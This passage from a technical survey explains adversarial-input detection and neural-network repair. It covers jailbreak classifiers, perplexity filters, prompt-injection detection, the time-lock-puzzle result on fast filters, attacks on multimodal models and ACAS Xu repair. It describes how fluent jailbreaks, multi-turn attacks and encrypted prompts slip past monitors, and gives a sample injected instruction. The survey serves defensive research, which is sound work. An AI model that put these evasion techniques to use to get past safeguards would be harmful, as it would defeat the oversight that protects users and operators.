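The third condition is the most restrictive. In the example above, the first feature falls by more than 60%, so the theorem doesn't cover that attack even though the detector catches it. In Li and Shoukry's plot of a real attack, a few features change by more than 75%. If that percentage is relative to the clean values, the attacks that inspired the design violate the condition.

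The threshold τ is another difficulty. Li and Shoukry show in their proof outline that, for any given perturbation, some value of τ makes the two distances disagree. But a deployed detector has to fix τ before the attack, and an attacker who knows its value can look for a perturbation that needs a different one. To cover the deployed detector, the proof would have to show that a single τ works against every allowed perturbation.

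In tests, KoALA caught 97% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with a precision of 96%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it caught 94% with a precision of 71%. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, KoALA flagged about 38% of the clean ones. It also replaces the classifier's last step and requires further training of the rest of the network, so operators who can't change their model can't use it.

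#### Rounding to prime numbers

*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares two representations of each image. The first is the network's internal features. For the second, the detector scales each pixel value up to a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, and a secret bit determines whether it rounds up or down. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41. An adversarial change can move an image far towards another class in the network's features, but should move it less among the rounded images.

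The detector compares the image's neighbours in the two versions using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one group of points match those within another.

According to one theorem, rounding a pixel to a prime removes any change no larger than the gap to the nearest prime. With four digits per pixel, that gap is at most about 0.0018, less than half of the smallest usual budget, 1/255. The theorem therefore covers few of the pixel changes in a typical attack. It also fails close to a prime. With two digits, 0.409 becomes 40 and may round down to 37, but 0.410 becomes 41, which is already prime. A change of 0.001 therefore alters the result, although the theorem should cover changes of up to 0.01.

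Another theorem limits the mismatch for a clean image. If its K nearest neighbours lie within a distance U₁ in one version and U₂ in the other, then

(Gromov–Wasserstein distance)² ≤ 4 × (1 − 1/K) × (U₁ + U₂)²

The limits U₁ and U₂ hold with high probability if the network's features don't vary too much and the gaps between primes aren't too large. A designer can compute the gaps and estimate the variation from clean data. But an upper limit for clean images doesn't show that adversarial images exceed it. Further theorems in the paper give a separation between clean and adversarial images and limit the errors of a detector that applies a simple threshold to the mismatch. The size of the separation depends on the perturbation, which an operator can't measure on a live input.

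The deployed detector feeds six scores to a trained classifier rather than applying a simple threshold. Three scores come from the image's nearest neighbours and three from points that summarize the whole training set. The theorems cover only nearest neighbours, and the detector also replaces the exact Gromov–Wasserstein distance with a faster approximation. The proofs give a reason to expect some of the scores to be informative, but they don't establish a limit on how many attacks the detector misses.

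### Rejecting arbitrary inputs

Other theoretical work sets no budget and lets attackers submit any input. It studies whether a system that may decline to answer can still avoid mistakes, but its results hold only if the right answers follow a rule from a known family.

Suppose each input is a number and the correct label is "high" above some unknown cutoff and "low" below it. In the examples so far, everything up to 0.42 was low and everything from 0.45 up was high. The learner can safely label any new input outside that gap, however strange it is, and abstain inside it. Ordinary inputs rarely fall in the gap, because so few have before. An attacker can submit any number of inputs from the gap, but the learner will abstain on them. A learner that had to answer could be wrong every time, since the attacker could keep choosing inputs from whatever gap remained.

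#### With the whole test batch

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied this problem in 2020. Their learner receives labelled training examples and a complete batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. It must make few mistakes on the inputs it labels and rarely abstain on ordinary ones. The batch shows where unusual inputs are concentrated. If two rules fit the training data but disagree about many test inputs, those inputs are probably not ordinary.

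In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) object that the whole test set is seldom available in advance. A service could collect a day's uploads before checking them, but a car has to check each camera frame as it arrives.

#### One input at a time

Goel and colleagues have the learner answer immediately. In each of T rounds,

1. the attacker either submits any input they like or lets an ordinary one through;
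2. the learner gives a label or abstains, without knowing where the input came from;
3. the learner finds out the correct label.

The total error is the number of wrong labels plus the number of ordinary inputs on which the learner abstained. Abstaining on the attacker's inputs does not add to the error.

The results depend on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family's rules can label in every possible way. For a cutoff on a line, d is 1. Goel and colleagues proved that if the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, the total error grows no faster than d² log T, however many inputs the attacker submits. Without that knowledge, they proved a bound of roughly √T, but only for families with d = 1 and for rules shaped like rectangles.

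*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that this difference is unavoidable. For one family with d = 1, every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected error of at least about √T. The attacker divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of input. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the learner can't tell which. Each time the learner abstains, there is about a 1/√T chance that the input was ordinary, and each time it answers, it has a similar chance of being wrong. Whichever it chooses, these chances add up to an expected error of about √T over T rounds.

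Edelman and Goel also give the first bound for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. The total error over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T and about 14 for log T.

These guarantees are hard to apply to deep networks. For a network with millions of parameters, d is typically in the millions or more, so d² log T would exceed the number of inputs most services ever receive. The learner also needs the correct label after each round, which a deployed classifier rarely gets. Goel and colleagues say their method for a known distribution can work with fewer labels, but it assumes exact knowledge of how ordinary inputs are distributed.

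#### An attack or a defence

Gluch and colleagues ask what happens when both sides have limited computing power. The 2026 version of their paper proves that every classification task that a modest amount of computation can learn has at least one of the following:

- an attack that works against every defender with much less computing power than the attacker;
- a defence that works against every attacker with much less computing power than the defender.

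"Much less" means less than roughly the square root of the stronger side's computation. If the stronger side can perform 10¹² operations, the result applies to opponents that can perform fewer than about a million. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which either some mixture of attacks does well against every defender or some mixture of defences does well against every attacker.

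The attacker submits a batch of inputs, and the defender answers each input and may flag the batch. The attack succeeds if the defender gets many answers wrong and flags the batch about as often as it would flag a natural one. A defence must answer most natural inputs correctly. Against each weaker attacker, it must also either answer most of the batch correctly or flag the batch at a noticeably different rate from a natural one.

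Requiring a different flag rate under attack is much weaker than requiring the defence to catch each bad input. Suppose the defence flags 10 of every 1,000 natural inputs. An attacker submits 1,000 inputs that all get wrong answers, and the defence flags 11 of them. If one extra flag per 1,000 counts as noticeable, the defence meets the definition despite missing 989 wrong answers. A drop to nine flags would also meet it. The operator might learn that an attack was under way, but not which answers to distrust. If the flags are independent, it would take about 90,000 inputs for a rise from 10 to 11 flags per 1,000 to reach three standard deviations.

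A difference that small is realistic for this theorem. With one choice of constants, a successful attack causes errors on at least 21% of the batch and changes the flag rate by at most 2 percentage points. The matching defence may get up to 54% of the batch wrong, or else its flag rate must differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. Other constants reduce the 54% to 25%, but they also reduce the guaranteed difference in flag rates to 0.005 percentage points.

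The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a task such as recognizing photographs. Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption to construct a task that has an attack of this kind, and show that any classification task can be turned into a related one that has such an attack. They also describe a simple family of rules that has a defence. For generative tasks, the result no longer holds if the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. They construct a generative task that, with this smaller gap, has neither an attack that beats every weaker defender nor a fixed defence that resists every weaker attacker. Their proof assumes that several cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

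## How are adversarial inputs to language models detected?

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a forbidden answer anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model will process for somebody else.

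Text has no natural perturbation budget, unlike images, where a person can't see a small enough change. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody inspects the prompts sent to a language model, so an attacker gains little by hiding a change and can add as much text as the model accepts. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead. The automated attack they studied ran language models 513,000 times, and they estimate that such attacks take at least 100,000 times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

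Robust accuracy with detection has no direct equivalent for text, because there is no set limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Developers instead pay people to attack a system and count how often they succeed. Some detectors look for signs that a machine has tampered with the prompt, and others for forbidden content, however the attacker words it.

### Perplexity filters

Some automated attacks add a string of characters to a prompt that no person would write. A perplexity filter looks for such strings by measuring how improbable the text is. If p(xᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after seeing the tokens before it, then

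log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [ log p(x₁) + … + log p(xₙ) ]

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known attack have a perplexity above 1,000 (cited in Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, *Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026).

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short adversarial string in a long one. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten added tokens have a perplexity of 8,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 36. A windowed filter scores short stretches of text separately, so it would find the stretch that scores 8,000.

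Jain and colleagues tested the plain and windowed perplexity filters with five small language models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without added strings, so harmful requests in plain English pass by design. The windowed filter caught every attack prompt, and the plain one missed 1% on one model and none on the others. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts and the windowed one 8.9%, with rates ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a filter that discards flagged prompts, but acceptable for one that passes them on to other checks.

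Fluent jailbreaks escape perplexity filters because they read like ordinary text. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 of them, mostly from public sources, and ran a windowed filter at five thresholds for each of six models. None of the 3,000 checks raised an alarm. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) showed that attackers who know about a perplexity filter can also evade it.

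The same experiment suggests how noisy such tests are. Phi-4, one of the six models, complied with 24 of the 100 prompts without a filter and 11 with one. The filter had flagged nothing, so it can't have caused the drop. Differences of that size between the other defences in the study may also be noise. The choice of model mattered more, since four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any filter.

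Erase-and-Check, another defence in the study, has a proven minimum detection rate for attacks that add tokens to the end of a harmful request. It deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a limit d, and runs a harmful-content filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the detector catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the request alone. The two filters its designers used caught 92% and 99% of harmful requests without added tokens.

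This protection takes a lot of computation, with 21 checks per prompt when d = 20. If the filter's errors were independent, a 1% false-positive rate per check would lead it to flag up to 19% of harmless prompts, but the errors are probably not independent because the versions are so similar. The proof also doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks, in which the harmful content is spread through the whole prompt. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time with Erase-and-Check and 13.3% without it.

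### Classifiers trained from written rules

To catch fluent prompts, a detector has to judge what the text means. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. The designers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is a permitted topic and buying restricted chemicals is a forbidden one. A language model then writes thousands of example requests and answers for each topic, and the designers add translations, paraphrases and versions in known jailbreak styles. They use these examples to train two classifiers, which are also language models.

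The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as it appears and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all such questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

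The second version had smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It refused 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds the designers had left out of training, while the model alone refused 14%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased computation by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with the prototype's broader constitution, it affected about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on how many topics a classifier covers.

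The input classifier accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak against the first generation did turn up in a bug bounty programme.

### Cascades and activation probes

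*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt, because a harmful answer can look harmless without the question. This classifier took 50% more compute to run than the separate input and output classifiers, so the designers looked for ways to use it less often.

Their solution was a cascade, in which the expensive classifier reads only what a cheap first check flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic,

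average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The first check can have a high false-positive rate, because its false alarms only trigger more computation and don't block anyone. In the first cascade, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and most of that went to the initial classifier.

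The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations. For each token, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, z. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's.

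Training the probe is awkward because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. The designers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training penalty at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z)

If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4, the third point gets 99.7% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious point, so the probe learns to avoid isolated false alarms.

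If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

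| System | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the computation needed to run one of its large models. It also refuses very few requests, although the two middle systems refused slightly fewer. In a million ordinary exchanges, the probe would pass 55,000 on for further checking and the system would refuse 500. Many of those 500 are probably false alarms, because harmful requests are rare.

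The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were so few breaches. If the final system were no more robust than the cascade of two classifiers, testers would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one breach in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement over the oldest system, although the test questions and the guarded models also changed.

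No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the cascade of two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Detectors in use in 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers one known technique, so it is closer to a test against a fixed attack than to a measure of general robustness.

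Since June 2026 Anthropic has also had its models assess their own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each answer, and the model reports whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may also make mistakes. Because the system helps reviewers decide where to look, a 1% false-positive rate is less of a problem than it would be for a system that blocks answers.

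Some misuse is visible only across several messages. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up evidence over a conversation:

G(now) = max(0, G(before) + evidence from the latest message)

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If four messages contribute −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, G ends at 0.9, and a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises no alarm. In the tests, the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded, because each message looked nearly harmless. Pratap and colleagues chose the rule for adding up evidence themselves, so another version might do better.

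A provider that deletes conversations can't review them later. In November 2026, Anthropic released a public test version of a service for customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

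A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Better detection rates would not have prevented this, or the software fault in tests of the 2025 prototype that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

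### Instructions hidden in documents

AI agents often read documents and web pages, so an attacker can try to redirect them by putting instructions there instead of messaging them directly. Detecting such an attack requires knowing where the text came from. "Send the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request from an agent's user, but may be an attack if it appears in an email the agent was asked to summarize. A classifier trained to spot forbidden topics would probably miss the attack, because invoices are not a forbidden topic.

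*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for the emails that an assistant retrieves. The filter adds little or no computation, since the model can produce the necessary probabilities as it processes the text. Like other perplexity filters, it should work only on attacks that people can't read as normal language. False alarms may be a bigger problem than in chat, because emails and documents often contain web addresses, code or mathematics, all of which have high perplexity. One threshold may therefore not suit every topic.

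An operator can also watch what the agent does after it reads the document. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that work this way, but when few sessions are hijacked, most of the detectors' alarms are false.

### Can a weaker system filter for a stronger one?

A filter that uses 1% as much computation as the model it guards can't repeat all of the model's work. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this can prevent the filter from detecting harmful prompts. For any varied source of harmless prompts, they construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones.

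The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a known amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example is to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping the remainder each time. There is no known shortcut without the primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16.

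In the proof, the answer to a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. A language model normally makes random choices when it writes text. The attacker's prompt generator instead takes these choices from the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompt reads like any other harmless prompt. The constructed model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect the hidden request.

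Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived. Ordinary models aren't built to search their prompts for encrypted instructions. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast filter without access to a model's internals can protect every model, but it doesn't show that any existing model has prompts of this kind. It is more specific than Gluch and colleagues' result on classification, which establishes that either an attack or a defence exists but not which.

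The theorem leaves several options open:

- a filter with about as much computing power as the model, which could solve the puzzle too;
- a detector that reads the model's activations, since the model has to decrypt the request before acting on it;
- a filter that reads the answer, if harmful answers are easy to recognize.

Anthropic's probe, exchange classifier and self-assessment each use at least one of these options, though none comes with a proof. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering answers, but it concerns answers whose harm is too hard to compute, so a filter could still recognize a plain recipe for a weapon.

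### Altered images still mislead models that can see

Many language models now accept images, which exposes them to the same small perturbations that fool image classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial or openly available models from early 2026. They altered images with projected gradient descent, a method from the previous decade, using public image-recognition networks and no access to the models under attack. They usually kept the changes within the common perturbation budget of 8/255.

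One test used eight altered photographs of famous historical events, and each model was asked five times whether the event was real. Another used 90 images, made by altering photographs of ten celebrities to resemble one another. The second test didn't include the Claude and GPT models because they refuse to identify people.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to recognize the celebrity | Named the celebrity the attacker chose |
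|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the model identify them as a particular other person. Automatic moderation also failed in one experiment, where two commercial services that detect explicit pictures flagged all ten originals but none of the 100 altered versions.

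The attacks were less effective on images with prominent text, because the models could read it. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Long answers sometimes mentioned the model's interpretation of the image, which could alert an attentive user. The changes were also sometimes visible in high-resolution images.

Jailbreak classifiers help little here. The user's question is innocent, and the model answers it normally but misidentifies what the image shows, so neither the prompt nor the answer has to contain anything forbidden. A detector would have to examine the image itself or the model's internal activity, as the sparse-autoencoder detector for such models does. Jie Zhang and colleagues doubt that defences of this kind will hold, given how quickly adaptive attacks have broken earlier ones. They also note that an attacker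 can test images privately before publishing one. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who prepared 50 images would have a 92% chance that at least one worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the surrounding system instead, for example by having models explain what they see, using cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures, or limiting how widely platforms spread a model's answers.

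## How is a network repaired so that it provably meets a safety property?

Formal repair, also called provable repair, requires a precise rule for the network to obey. Such rules are easier to write when the inputs are a few physical measurements than when they are photographs or text. Researchers therefore often test repair methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

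### A rule for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for the computers on many unmanned aircraft. Neural networks can approximate the table in about 2 megabytes (Cohen and Stricman, 2022, *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*). There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at similar heights. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no change of course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

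The networks sometimes give dangerous advice where the table did not. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for them. One states that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, write it in the form "P implies Q":

P: 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960

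Q: y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄

Here y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the scores for the four turns. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A relative heading of 3.10 is almost half a turn, so the aircraft are flying nearly head-on. If P is false, the rule demands nothing. If P is true, at least one turn must score higher than "clear of conflict", but the rule doesn't specify which. (The original networks give their preferred advisory the lowest score. Leino and colleagues reverse this, and so does the account here.)

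Katz and colleagues found that 36 of the 45 networks broke at least one of the rules that applied to them.

### How a verifier checks a rule

A verifier calculates with ranges, as the certified detectors do. It computes a range guaranteed to contain every output possible under P. If everything in that range satisfies Q, this proves the property.

A small network from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows what can happen:

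h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

Suppose y must not be negative when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Both h₁ and h₂ then lie between 0 and 8, which only shows that y is at least −0.6. This bound is too loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 8 for the same input, since h₁ reaches 8 only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is −1. The verifier therefore splits the region at x₂ = 0. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₂ is at most 2, so y is at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0. By symmetry, the same bound holds when x₂ is between −1 and 0, which proves that y is never negative in the region.

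If the rule covered values of x₁ up to 8, it would be false, because the input (8, 1) gives y = −0.6. A verifier can return this input as a counterexample.

Some verifiers keep splitting the problem until they find a proof or a counterexample, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) explain in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* that others stop at a set limit and return "unknown". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, put the practical limit at hundreds of neurons for exact solver-based methods and about 100,000 for methods that may return "unknown".

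### Changing the weights

Repairing a network requires determining whether any choice of weights would make it obey a rule. In the worst case, this is harder than verification, which only checks whether the network obeys the rule with its current weights. Cohen and Strichman gave the repair problem directly to a general-purpose logic solver and could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

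Repairing a network is difficult because each weight affects both a neuron's total and, through that total, whether the neuron is on or off after ReLU. As a weight changes, the output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use two copies of the network. One copy stays unchanged and determines which neurons are on for each input, and the other uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. The copies start out identical, so together they behave exactly like the original network. The repair changes one layer of the copy that computes the output. This doesn't affect which neurons are on for a given input, so the output is a linear function of the changes. Finding the smallest repair is then a linear program, which means minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities,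 and standard software can solve it efficiently.

Their example is a network with one input and one output. It returns −0.5 for an input of 0.5 and −1 for an input of 1.5. The repair must bring the output for 0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and the output for 1.5 to between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three of the parameters in the first layer, the new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

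N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Lowering N′(0.5) to −0.8 requires a Δ₂ of at least 0.6. But that also lowers N′(1.5) to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ have to raise it by 1.7. Δ₃ can do this with a smaller change than Δ₄ because its effect is multiplied by 1.5. The smallest repair is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0.

The same method works for a rule that covers a whole region. The on-off patterns divide the region into pieces, and the output is linear on each piece. If linear limits on the output hold at the corners of a piece, they hold everywhere inside it, so the linear program only has to include the corners.

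#### What the method repaired

For networks the size of ACAS Xu, the available software could find the linear pieces only in two-dimensional regions, but the rules cover five-dimensional ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired one network on ten two-dimensional slices of the region covered by one rule. The rule allowed either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express "or", so at each corner of a piece they required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher.

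The repair took 21.2 seconds and caused no errors on 5,466 test inputs that the network had previously handled correctly. Another test used 5,466 inputs from outside the slices, all of which had made the original network break the rule. The repaired network still broke it on 290 of them. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the rule only on the slices.

The largest network in their tests was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, cut down to nine classes. They repaired it to correctly label 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. With the best choice of layer, this took eight and a half minutes, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell 5.3 percentage points from 93.6%. Further training on the same 752 photographs also corrected them all, but it took over an hour and lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. The linear program proved that no suitable change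 existed for two of the ten layers, and it ran out of time on another.

When the safety property covers a finite list of photographs, anyone can check the repair by running the repaired network on each one, and the difficult part is finding the weights. A property that covers a region of inputs needs a proof, because nobody can run the network on every input in the region.

### Correcting neurons where verification fails

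A single set of new weights has to work for every input. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, avoid this by making different corrections in different parts of the input space. Their method

1. runs a verifier on the region that P describes, and halves the region repeatedly where verification fails;
2. finds a counterexample in each small region that still fails;
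3. picks the neuron with the most influence on the violation and fixes its output at a new value;
4. runs the verifier on the region again, and adjusts more neurons if it still fails.

The neuron's new value is ζ − η∇, where ζ is its output on the counterexample, ∇ is the rate at which the violation grows with that output, and η is a step size. At runtime, a gate checks whether the input lies in one of the repaired regions. If it does, the system uses the neuron settings for that region. Otherwise, it runs the original network.

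Dong and colleagues tried this on 36 ACAS Xu tasks, each consisting of one network and one rule that it broke. The verifier found between 2 and 22 failing regions per task. The method repaired an average of 98.46% of them, changing about three of the network's 300 neurons in each. It repaired every region in 32 tasks and left a total of six regions unrepaired in the other four. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input falls in an unrepaired region, which amounts to using a detector where repair has failed.

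Each task took about six minutes, nearly all of it spent on verification. To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues sampled inputs from the region each rule covers, keeping only those where the original network already obeyed the rule. The repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on 97.51% of these inputs on average, and on 91.67% in the worst task. The training data are not public, so nobody could check whether the changed advisories were better or worse.

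The gate matters more for larger networks. Dong and colleagues also repaired image classifiers so that every image close to a chosen one got the right label. When they applied one of these local corrections to all images, their largest CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 60% of its original accuracy on average.

### Correcting the output

Leino and colleagues leave the network alone and add a final step, the self-correcting layer, which rearranges the scores whenever they break a rule. For each input, the layer

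1. checks which rules apply, meaning those whose P is true;
2. returns the scores unchanged if they satisfy every Q that applies;
3. otherwise looks for a set of requirements of the form "class A above class B" that would satisfy every Q and doesn't contradict itself;
4. puts the classes in an order that meets those requirements, and gives the highest score to the first class, the next highest to the second, and so on.

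A set of requirements contradicts itself if it contains a loop, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. If several sets would work, the layer gives priority to one that keeps the network's top class on top.

Under another ACAS Xu rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the intruder is distant and much slower. Leino and colleagues consider a case in which a network violates this rule.

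| Advisory | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

To satisfy the rule, "clear of conflict" has to score higher than at least one turn. Here the layer puts it above weak right. One order that does this is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. The layer then assigns the original scores (900, 500, 300, 140 and 100) in that order. Weak left still has the highest score, so the aircraft gets the same advice as before. Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and strong left would also have satisfied the rule, with a smaller correction.

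The straight-ahead rule can force a change of advice. If "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the correction must give a turn the highest score instead. Any turn would satisfy the rule, so the proof doesn't show that the new advice is the best turn, or even a good one.

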